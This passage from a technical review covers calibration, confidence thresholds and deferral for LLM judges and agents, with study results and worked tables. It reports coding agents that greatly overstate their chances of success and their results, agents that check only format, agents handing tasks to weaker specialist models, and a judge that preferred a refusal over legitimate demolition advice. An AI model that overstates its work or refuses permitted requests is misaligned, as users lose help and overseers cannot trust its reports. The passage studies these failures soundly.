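Xu and colleagues compared their method only with random routing, so their results show that u helps, but not that it beats a margin threshold. Routing on the margin would be a harder test and requires no extra computation. They also didn't compare their method with routing by subject. At the lowest threshold, accuracy rose by about 24 points on both mathematics and code, but by only 6 on chat and 1.5 on safety, so a system that sent every question about mathematics or code to the judge might do nearly as well.

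Xu and colleagues also used the router while training a chatbot. For each of 19,456 prompts, the chatbot wrote four answers, and each answer's training signal was its average margin over the other three. A verdict from the judge counted as a margin of 2 for the better answer, or 0 for a tie.

| Training signal | Share sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
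|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Fast model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Routed by uncertainty | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Routed at random | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The confidence intervals on Arena-Hard extend about 2 points either way, so the 1.3-point lead over random routing could be due to chance. On MT-Bench, random routing also scored 7.71 when it sent only 6.4% of comparisons to the stronger judge. The router has a clear advantage on the benchmark comparisons but not in the chatbots it helped to train.

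### Reconsidering when two verdicts are close

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin to decide which comparisons need more work, although it isn't a reward margin. Its model, an LLM judge based on Qwen3-14B, first gives a one-token verdict, A or B. The margin is the absolute difference between the log probabilities of the two verdicts. If the margin is at least 5, the first verdict stands. Otherwise, the same model writes out a comparison of the answers and gives a final verdict.

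A model could easily learn to always repeat its first verdict. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues included each training example twice, with the first verdict forced to be A in one copy and B in the other, and rewarded the model only when its final verdict was correct. Forcing the first verdict may have mattered less than they suggest. When both models reconsidered every comparison, the one trained with the full method averaged 82.9% across three benchmarks, and the one trained without forced verdicts averaged 82.7%.

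| Benchmark | Never reconsiders | Reconsiders below a margin of 5 | Always reconsiders | Share reconsidered at 5 | Average tokens written at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 32.7% | 298 |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 41.3% | 505 |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 66.1% | 1,114 |
| Average | 76.8% | 81.1% | 82.9% | | |

Reconsidering only the close comparisons achieved about 70% of the average gain from reconsidering every comparison. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasons about every comparison wrote about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. Reconsidering only close comparisons saved the least computation on JudgeBench, whose difficult pairs have objectively correct answers, because most margins there were below 5.

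Zhu and colleagues don't report a random baseline for this gate, but one can be estimated from their error counts. The first verdict was right on about 77.3% of all RM-Bench pairs, and reconsidering every pair would have added 10.3 points. Reconsidering a random 41.3% should give about 81.5%, while the margin threshold gave 84.9%. The same calculation for RewardBench gives 92.6% at random and 94.2% with the threshold. (These accuracies are higher than those in the table, possibly because the table weights each category equally.) So the margin helped identify the comparisons worth reconsidering.

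However, the margins greatly overstated how likely the first verdict was to be right. A log-probability margin of at least 5 implies an error rate of at most 0.7%, but first verdicts with such margins were wrong 3.0% of the time on RewardBench, 12.5% on RM-Bench and 22.9% on JudgeBench. In one case, a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own land. The model rated a refusal above practical advice on demolition, with a margin of 5.62, and gave the same verdict when made to reconsider. On RM-Bench, reconsidering would have corrected 44% of the errors with wide margins.

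### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The same threshold can give error rates of 3% or 23%, so choosing one requires labelled comparisons. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a way to choose a threshold that allows for luck in the labelled sample. For example, an engineer might want at most 10% of accepted verdicts to be wrong, and accept a 10% risk of choosing a threshold that misses this target.

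1. The judge compares a calibration set of labelled pairs and states its confidence in each verdict.
2. Starting from a strict threshold, the engineer counts the accepted pairs, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. The engineer finds the highest true error rate that would still give k or fewer errors in n pairs at least 10% of the time. This is the upper bound.
4. If the bound is at most 10%, the engineer loosens the threshold and repeats the test. At the first failure, the search stops and the last threshold that passed becomes the final one.

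In an invented calibration set of 200 pairs, the search would go as follows.

| Minimum confidence | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 5.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 70 | 2 | 2.9% | 7.4% | Pass |
| 0.85 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 130 | 9 | 6.9% | 10.7% | Fail, so stop |
| 0.70 | 170 | 16 | 9.4% | 13.0% | Not tested |
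| 0.50 | 200 | 26 | 13.0% | 16.6% | Not tested |

The engineer would choose 0.85 and leave half the pairs undecided. Simply picking the loosest threshold with an observed error below 10% would give 0.70 and leave only 15% undecided, but the true error rate at that threshold could easily be above 10%.

To pass, a threshold must accept at least 22 pairs if none are wrong, 38 if one is wrong and 52 if two are. The search therefore can't start at a threshold so strict that it accepts fewer than 22.

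Jung and colleagues extend the method to a chain of judges, each receiving the pairs that cheaper judges left undecided. They calibrate a separate threshold for each judge on the pairs it receives, and divide the 10% risk equally among the judges. With three judges, each threshold needs at least 33 accepted pairs without an error, compared with 22 for a single judge.

The judge's confidence is the average of its probabilities over five prompts, each containing five examples of a different annotator's choices. This method reduced GPT-4's expected calibration error on AlpacaEval to 0.095, from 0.217 with its ordinary probabilities.

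### How often thresholds missed the target

Jung and colleagues tested their chain (Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4) on 1,000 random splits of each dataset into calibration and test pairs. The table gives the share of splits in which agreement with people on the accepted test pairs fell below the target. The two simpler methods used GPT-4 alone. One accepted verdicts when GPT-4's confidence was at least the target (0.9 for a 90% target), and the other was the naive search.

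| Dataset | Target agreement | Confidence at face value | Naive search | Chain with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 90% | 58.0% | 52.5% | 9.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 99.9% | 45.6% | 9.0% |
| Auto-J (chatbot answers) | 80% | 97.6% | 43.5% | 9.8% |

A naive search missed the target about half the time, as expected, because it aims exactly at the target. The chain met the target about as often as guaranteed, with similar coverage (56% on TL;DR, compared with 58% for the naive search). The guarantee also held on Chatbot Arena when the calibration and test pairs came from different chatbots.

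People disagreed more about the pairs that the chain left undecided. On average, 82% of annotators chose the more popular answer in those pairs, compared with 90% in the pairs it decided. Some of the undecided pairs are therefore matters of taste, and an even stronger judge would help little with them.

### A looser rule

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a rule that leaves fewer pairs undecided. It picks the loosest threshold at which

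(errors + 1) / accepted pairs ≤ target error rate.

In the worked calibration set, the rule gives a threshold of 0.70, because (16 + 1) / 170 is exactly 10%. It accepts 170 pairs, while the method from *Trust or Escalate* accepts 100, but its guarantee is weaker. Badshah and colleagues state that the error rate among accepted pairs stays within the target on average over calibration sets, so the error rate at an individual engineer's threshold may well exceed the target.

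Even the average can exceed the target if the confidence signal is useless. Suppose a judge is wrong on 12% of pairs whatever its confidence, so every threshold gives an error rate of 12%. The rule allows a threshold that accepts ten pairs with no errors, and the ten most confident verdicts will all be right in 28% of calibration sets. In those cases, the engineer would get a threshold that appears to meet a 10% target but has an error rate of 12%.

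Badshah and colleagues tested the rule with a better signal, using four judges on three benchmarks and a target error rate of 10%. The rule met the target in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, with an average error among accepted pairs between 9.7% and 9.9%. Accepting every verdict with a stated probability above 90% missed the target in 11 of the 12, with error rates as high as 25.1%. The naive search had average error rates between 10.1% and 12.4%.

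*SCOPE* also uses a different confidence signal from these two baselines. It asks the judge about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averages the probabilities. If a judge gives answer A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first and 25% when it comes second, the average is 60%, which is a near tie. Much of the confidence in the first verdict came from A's position. With the smallest judge, coverage on MT-Bench was 24.6%, compared with 10.2% for the naive search, but some of that improvement must come from the better signal rather than the rule.

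### Learning to rank confidence

Jung and colleagues assume that errors become more common as the threshold loosens. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that higher confidence did not always mean better agreement with people, for example in Llama 3 8B's verdicts on Chatbot Arena. In such cases, a strict threshold can fail even though a looser one would pass, so the search for a threshold may stop too early.

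To fix this, they train a small neural network to produce the confidence score. Its inputs are the judge's probabilities under many sets of example annotations, up to 155 sets when there are five annotators with five examples each. The network is trained to score cases where the judge agreed with people higher than cases where it didn't, by at least a minimum gap. Training also adjusts the size of this gap, because a wider gap separates the cases more clearly but is harder to achieve.

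Jin and colleagues used this score in the search from *Trust or Escalate*, set to guarantee 85% agreement in 90% of runs. They used a chain of Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-OSS 120B.

| Dataset | Runs that met the target, original confidence | Runs that met the target, learned confidence | Coverage, original | Coverage, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 90.8% | 94.8% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
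| Chatbot Arena | 90.2% | 92.7% | 51.8% | 56.4% |
| TL;DR | 73.6% | 79.2% | 45.8% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons) | 46.9% | 51.6% | 31.0% | 36.9% |

The learned score improved both measures on every dataset, but it needed about 3,000 extra training examples per dataset and still failed to meet the guarantee on two of the four. With a chain that started from Mistral-7B, it failed to meet the guarantee on all four, reaching the target in 43% to 82% of runs.

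Badly ordered confidence doesn't fully explain these failures. If the search stops at the first failure, it can end on a bad threshold only if the first bad threshold it reaches passes by luck, which should happen at most 10% of the time in any order. The limited number of test pairs adds some noise to the measured agreement, but a success rate of 47% suggests that the experiment departed from the theorem's conditions in another way.

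In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) avoid the assumption about ordering. Their method is for question answering, but it would work equally well for comparisons. The engineer fixes a list of thresholds in advance, divides the permitted risk equally among them, and takes the loosest one that passes. With ten thresholds and a 10% risk, each test runs at 1%, so a threshold needs at least 44 accepted cases without an error instead of 22. Their experiments left out this correction, so the results don't test the guarantee.

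They do show that some targets are out of reach. With Vicuna-7B, which got 41% of questions wrong on a commonsense benchmark, none of 100 splits produced a threshold for a 5% error rate. With Vicuna-13B, 14 splits did, and the average error on new questions in those splits was 5.5%. Even the corrected guarantee would allow this, because finding no threshold counts as a success. An engineer who finds a threshold only after many failed attempts therefore has reason to be suspicious of it.

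### What the guarantees cover

This kind of guarantee applies to the average error among all accepted pairs, so the judge can be much less reliable on the closest of them. In the worked calibration set, a threshold of 0.70 gives an observed error of 9.4%. But the judge was wrong on 7 of the 40 pairs with confidence between 0.70 and 0.80, or 17.5%, and on none of the 40 pairs above 0.95. To guarantee an error of at most 10% on the near ties, the engineer would have to calibrate on them separately, and would probably fail with an error rate of 17.5%. The guarantee also doesn't cover real ties, because Badshah and colleagues removed them from their data.

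The guarantees also require new pairs to come from the same source as the calibration pairs. That condition fails when a chatbot trains against the judge's verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* reports encouraging results from a test with different chatbots, but those chatbots had not trained against the judges. In the training runs by Xu and colleagues, unfamiliar answers could raise u and send more comparisons to the judge, but u does not guarantee an error rate. To keep a guarantee valid during training, an engineer would have to collect new labels on the current chatbot's answers and choose the threshold again. For a 10% target, that takes at least 22 accepted pairs each time, and about 100 if the judge is wrong on 5% of them.

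## Experiments with agents that can ask, stop or hand over

An LLM judge compares two finished answers, whereas an agent deciding whether to ask for help has to predict how its own work will turn out, often before doing much of it. Most experiments on these decisions use the agent's stated chance of success or the probabilities of the words it writes, not a reward margin, so they are only indirect evidence about margins.

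### Agents' predictions of their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three leading coding models of the time on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software changes that usually affect several files. One copy of a model did the task, and a second copy estimated the chance that the first would succeed, once before the work began and again after reading the finished patch. The second copy could read files but not run code. In another version, it had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate.

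| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before (AUROC) | Predicted after (AUROC) | Predicted after a bug search (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

All nine averages are far too high. A developer who knew each model's overall success rate and predicted it for every task would have done better. This constant prediction has Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the agents' best scores were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

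The AUROC figures matter more for deferral, and they are low. Suppose Claude's estimates were normally distributed, with the same spread for successes and failures. If a developer accepted only the half of its patches with the highest estimates, the success rate would rise from 27% to about 30% using estimates from an ordinary review, or about 35% using estimates from a bug search.

Reading the patch did not make the estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures, and may have made them worse. On one task, involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on the exact name of an option it could not look up. After seeing a plausible patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than after an ordinary review, but with 100 tasks, each AUROC is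 uncertain by at least 0.12 either way.

The bug search lowered the estimates and cost about twice as much per task. For GPT, it lowered them by almost the same amount on successes and failures, so it was no better than rescaling. Platt scaling of the ordinary estimates reached an ECE of 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failures than on successes, as a deferral rule requires, but neither difference was statistically significant.

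Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. Claude's average fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, but it fell slightly more on runs that went on to succeed (by 46 points) than on runs that failed (by 38). The decline therefore doesn't show that Claude noticed when it was in trouble, and an engineer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have cancelled successful runs at least as often as failing ones.

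Agreement between models was no more reliable as a signal. Before the work began, the three models made the same prediction about success on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug search, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Some failures may be impossible to predict. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) built four scientific tasks that give a coding agent access to published specialist models, and ran each configuration of the agent five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not others. For these configurations, an estimate made before a run can at best give the share of runs that will finish.

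### Confidence from the whole run

An agent's stated confidence can rank outcomes usefully and still greatly overstate success. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared it with signals from token probabilities, the probabilities an agent gave to the words it wrote. The paper's method summarises these probabilities over the whole run in 48 statistics, such as how confidence changes between steps, how much it fluctuates within a step, and how high it is at the first and last steps. A logistic regression then estimates the probability of success from these statistics. The table shows results for the version that drops the least useful statistics, on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE).

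| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE, AUROC | GPQA: ECE, AUROC | HLE: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.656, 0.614 |
| Token probabilities, last step | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 |
| Same, with temperature scaling | 0.071, 0.698 | 0.139, 0.610 | 0.436, 0.628 |
| Statistics of the whole run | 0.068, 0.752 | 0.102, 0.706 | 0.031, 0.644 |

On HLE, stated confidence was off by 66 percentage points on average but was still higher for successes than for failures 61% of the time. Using statistics of the whole run instead nearly eliminated the calibration error but raised the 61% only to 64%. These statistics would therefore greatly help a system that refuses all work below a 50% chance of success, but would add very little for one that can send a fixed tenth of its runs to a reviewer.

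Temperature scaling helped less on HLE because it can move probabilities towards 50% but not across it, and the agent succeeded on far fewer than half of the questions. Platt scaling has an intercept, so it can move probabilities past 50%.

The method's rankings transferred to new tasks much better than its probabilities did. When the researchers trained it on multiple-choice questions and applied it to HLE, its AUROC was 0.645, the same as after training on HLE itself, but its ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.504. A small labelled sample from the new task might correct this error. When they moved the method from SimpleQA to GPQA, however, its AUROC also fell, from 0.706 to 0.629, and rescaling the probabilities would not reverse that drop.

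A version trained on seven benchmarks and tested on GAIA, a set of research tasks that need tools, had an ECE of 0.118 and an AUROC of 0.647. A version trained directly on GAIA had a worse ECE (0.142) but a better AUROC (0.686). The general version is therefore better for reporting a probability to a user, and the GAIA-trained version is better for choosing which runs to defer. The success labels came from a language model that agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time, which makes small differences between the methods less reliable.

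Lin and colleagues measured the calibration of four models at checkpoints during runs of up to 50 steps. Pooling the checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number is informative because easy runs finish early, so a run still going at step 40 is probably in trouble.

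### Reward models that score attempts

A developer can also train a separate model to score an agent's attempts. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model for software agents that judges an attempt without running tests. The paper reports ECE and AUROC for the model's scores because the model has to score each attempt individually and separate successes from failures.

| Agent whose attempts it scored | AUROC | ECE | Tasks solved by choosing the best of 32 attempts |
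|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands-LM-32B | 0.748 | 0.080 | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

These AUROC figures are well above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured for stated confidence. If scores had separated Claude's successful patches from its failures this well, accepting the top-scoring half would have raised the success rate from 27% to about 42%, instead of 30% or 35%. The comparison is loose, since the tasks and agents differ. A model can also raise its AUROC across many tasks by recognising the easy ones, which doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task.

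Calibration depended heavily on the training data. On one set of attempts, models trained on different mixtures of three datasets had AUROCs from 0.776 to 0.814 and ECEs from 0.033 to 0.138. The worst-calibrated model had a higher AUROC than the best-calibrated one, and it solved slightly more tasks when choosing among 32 attempts (59.6% against 58.4%). A developer who picked a reward model by how well it chooses among attempts could therefore easily get one whose probabilities are unsafe to use with a threshold.

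### How sure a model has to be before it acts

An agent that accurately estimates its own reliability still has to decide how much risk to accept. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested this choice with eight language models. Their main experiments used records of human decisions on hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film ratings. Each model predicted the recorded decision, saw its own prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

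The researchers supplied the confidence signal by including a rule of thumb and its accuracy in each prompt, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They could then find each model's threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. Under Chow's rule, a model should escalate below an accuracy of 1 − 1/R if an error is R times as bad as an escalation, so each threshold implies a value of R.

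| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | No finite value |

The researchers' linear fit predicts that the last two models would escalate more than half the time even if the rule of thumb were always right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Swapping one model for another may therefore change the escalation rate drastically, even with the same instructions.

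The researchers removed the rule of thumb and compared escalation rates to infer the models' estimates of their own accuracy. The implied estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an implied 80% against an actual 78%, but only because large errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

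The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the best threshold 75%. The table shows how often each model chose correctly between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither costs nor extra reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extra reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and extra reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

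Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason before choosing. GPT-5-mini benefited from either stated costs or reasoning, perhaps because its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

Fine-tuning worked better still, after the researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the steps of reading the accuracy from the prompt, multiplying the error rate by R, and escalating if the result is above 1. The model then chose correctly in essentially every case, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training. When the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model used an invented figure and chose correctly about 84% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can learn to apply Chow's rule reliably. It is weaker evidence about agents that have to estimate their own chance of error. The human is also always right in this design, because the human's recorded decision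 defines the correct answer.

### Asking about an unclear request

A hard task and an unclear request can both lower an agent's confidence, but only the unclear request calls for a question to the user. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates the two by having the agent state two numbers at every step, its confidence in the action it has chosen and its uncertainty about what the user wants. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, the agent asks for clarification instead of acting. For example, an agent sent to buy "a shirt" should ask about the size even if it is able to use the shop's website.

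Matsnev tested the method with five language models on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked necessary details, and compared it with two methods that use a single stated confidence. Each method was scored by F1, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of unclear tasks on which the agent asked one. On household tasks, the method's average F1 was 73% higher than with the simpler alternative and 36% higher than with the other, which lets the agent see its earlier confidence. On shopping tasks, the method had the highest F1 with all five models.

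An agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of 0.67 on such a test, because half of its questions would be needed and it would miss no unclear tasks. In ordinary use, fewer requests are likely to be unclear, so the same agent would score much lower and irritate users. An agent whose threshold was tuned on an even mix of clear and unclear tasks will therefore probably ask too often.

### Passing single actions to a larger model

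Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, let a small model run the agent and call on a larger one for uncertain steps. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then an action. The system calculates

uncertainty = −(1/L) · Σ log p(token),

the average negative log probability of the L tokens in the action. If the result is above a threshold, the system discards the action, and the large model reasons from scratch and acts instead. The researchers set the threshold so that the large model would take over about five times per episode.

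Before choosing this signal, they had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps by a small model as right or wrong. Uncertainty in the action separated right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Uncertainty in the reasoning reached only 0.62, presumably because the same thought can be worded in many ways. Actions can have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a mug is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, the model will split its probability between them and appear uncertain, although a larger model could do no better than pick one.

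The table gives success rates with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and MiniGrid requires an agent to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid.

| System | ALFWorld | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 85.5% |
| Uncertain steps passed to the large model | 80.8% | 95.0% |
| Random steps passed to the large model | 77.0% | 93.0% |
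| Large model alone | 78.3% | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the agent that handed over uncertain steps matched the large model while using it for about 15% of steps, which cut the cost from $45.21 to $16.25. Handing over steps at random achieved 8.7 of the 12.5 points of improvement, so most of the gain came simply from using a better model for some steps, as with routing between scorers. The remaining 3.8 points could be chance in this one pairing, though handing over uncertain steps also beat random handovers in the other pairings that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried.

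### When a warning comes

On ALFWorld, the handovers clustered late in the episodes. The researchers attribute this to the small model becoming less certain as it goes further down a wrong path. If so, the signal partly detects that the run has already gone wrong. The late handovers still helped because an agent that has searched the wrong cupboards can still search the right ones, but they would not have helped after an action that can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong person. On MiniGrid, the handovers had two peaks, one near the start, after an unfavourable starting position, and one later.

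Random handovers are a weak comparison here because they fall evenly across the episode. Given the results from Lin and colleagues, a stronger baseline would hand over after a fixed number of steps, without using token probabilities, and it might capture much of the benefit.

A warning has to be accurate and early enough to act on, but earlier warnings are usually less accurate. The invented figures below describe 100 runs that would fail without help.

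| Step at which the warning comes | Failing runs it identifies | Share still recoverable | Runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| 25 | 60 | 65% | 39 |
| 45 | 85 | 20% | 17 |

The last warning is the most accurate but the least useful. Most of the calibration figures from Zhang, Xiong and Wu are for finished runs, so they correspond to an even later warning. A warning at that point can alert a user not to trust a report, or trigger a second attempt, but it comes too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder.

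Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice of moment as part of the problem. A small model writes an answer token by token and updates its belief b that the finished answer will be right. Suppose that a larger model would be right with probability q, handing over costs γ, an error costs L, and each of the remaining T − t tokens costs κ. Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L, and finishing the answer has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. The first is lower when

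b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Without the last term, this is the earlier rule that the recipient's advantage must exceed the penalty for deferring. The last term favours handing over early, because the system then avoids generating the rest of an answer it may throw away.

The formula leaves out a third option, writing a little more before deciding. In a simulation with 40-token answers, q was 0.9, γ was 0.15, L was 1 and κ was 0.002. With these values, the formula requires a belief of 0.83 at the first token, but the small model is initially right only 60% of the time. The system therefore handed over 62% of cases immediately. Shaikh calculated the best policy by working backwards from the last token. Its threshold for handing over was between 0.02 and 0.08 early in the answer and rose to 0.75 at the end. This policy was more accurate than the formula (96.0% against 93.4%) and handed over fewer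 cases (40% against 68%).

Waiting was worthwhile because each token was cheap and informative. When Shaikh made tokens ten times as expensive, the best policy was to hand over almost everything during the first half of the answer.

Shaikh also tested a simpler version, with one fixed threshold, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the large one had 7 billion and solved 80.9%. The belief came from three running averages: how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, the log probability of the token it chose, and the gap between its two most likely tokens. That gap is a kind of margin, though not a reward margin. The belief's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end.

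With the threshold at 0.5, the system handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through the answer, and solved 74.7%. Handing over a random 37% would be expected to solve about 69%. To reach 75%, a system that let the small model finish before deciding needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone, while the system with early handovers needed slightly fewer than the small model alone. This count makes early handover look more efficient than it is, because a token from the larger model takes several times as much computation as one from the small model.

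Two limits would apply to any signal. First, the large model also failed on 43 of the small model's 97 failures, so even with perfect handovers the system could solve only 83.3% of tasks. Second, some wrong answers looked confident throughout. In the simulation, when 30% of failures produced the same signals as successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a developer watching only that rate might have thought the system was improving.

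*ReDAct* and Shaikh's system both base their decisions on token probabilities, and neither tests reward margins for this purpose. A reward model could instead score several candidate actions at each step, and the agent could hand over whenever the top two scores are close. To match the signal in *ReDAct*, the reward model's margins would have to separate right steps from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.7. *SWE-RM* exceeds that on whole attempts, but a single step is harder to score because most of its consequences haven't happened yet. Near ties between equally good actions would also cause needless handovers.

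### Handing over to a weaker model

Agents also hand over when they shouldn't. In one task from Wiedmann and colleagues, agents answered 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy. The language model running the agent answered 96.7% correctly on its own. The agent's sandbox contained AstroSage-8B, an older model specialised in astronomy, which scored 67.1%. Agents used the specialist in 99.8% of runs and averaged 68.5%. They used it even when the instructions didn't mention it, and on a similar set of medical questions they used a weaker medical model in every run.

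The recipient was almost 30 points worse, so under the learning-to-defer rule the agents should, on average, not have handed over. They could have discovered this by answering a few questions themselves and comparing the results. The researchers suggest that the agents may have assumed a specialist must be better. The sandbox was stocked with specialist models, which may have encouraged that assumption. A threshold on the agent's own confidence would not have prevented these handovers unless the agent also had a realistic view of the specialist's ability.

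Telling agents to check their work made little difference. Across the tasks, the share of runs that checked an answer against reference data rose only from 19% to 22% as the instructions became stricter, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. When agents had a tool that scored their current answer against the correct one, the share that checked against reference data roughly tripled, scores rose, and agents overestimated their results much less, though the tool did not help much on the astronomy questions. Real systems don't have the correct answers, but they could offer agents a set of solved examples. Giving an agent a test it can run seems more likely to improve its decisions than asking it to be careful.

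### Training a model to abstain

Training a model to say "I don't know" reduces errors, but it may do so by improving the answers instead of the decision to abstain. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, separate the two effects on factual questions. If a model answers a share c of questions, its error rate on those is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) · G_dis,

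where r₀ is the original model's error rate on all questions. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered, and G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

For example, suppose that a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, then learns to abstain on 30, including 24 that it would have got wrong. That leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 23%. If training also corrects five of the remaining errors, the error rate falls to 16%, although the model has become no better at choosing when to abstain.

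The researchers applied this to TruthRL, a training method that uses the reward scheme described earlier, with 0 for abstaining. They compared it with withholding the original model's least confident answers, at the same coverage. The simplest confidence signal was the average log probability of the answer's tokens. A stronger one, semantic entropy, has the model answer several times and measures how much the meanings vary. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the answers that TruthRL withheld would have been wrong, compared with 59.5% for the simple signal and 84.6% for semantic entropy. Training to abstain therefore brought no advantage over a good confidence signal in choosing what to withhold, although TruthRL still gave better answers.

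This suggests training a model only to answer correctly and using a threshold to decide when it abstains. The table compares average error rates at TruthRL's coverage. The probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right.

| Method | Error rate on answered questions |
|---|---|
| Original model, semantic entropy | 31.3% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% |
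| Model trained for accuracy, semantic entropy | 27.4% |
| Model trained for accuracy, probe | 26.0% |

The differences between the last three rows are small, and TruthRL did better in 10 of 27 individual comparisons with the probe. However, the threshold has the practical advantage that an engineer can adjust it. In theory, changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should raise the confidence it needs before answering from 25% to 75%, but coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine settings. Training for accuracy often weakened the model's confidence signals, though refitting the probe after training largely avoided this.

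Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared reinforcement learning with a separately trained selector, using Qwen3-14B. The selector reads a question and a proposed answer and gives raw scores to the words "True" and "False". The difference between the two scores works much like a reward margin, and Platt scaling turns it into a probability that the answer is right. The system shows the answer only if this probability exceeds a threshold, which was 65% or 85% in the main tests.

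With the selector, the system answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, up from 20.2% with the original model's own calibrated True/False score, and the error rate among its answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Out of 100 questions, it gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, while the number of wrong ones stayed between four and five. Both methods chose from the same answers, so the improvement came from better decisions about which ones to give. Reinforcement learning brought no consistent gain, but it used only 504 training questions, while the selector used 2,000.

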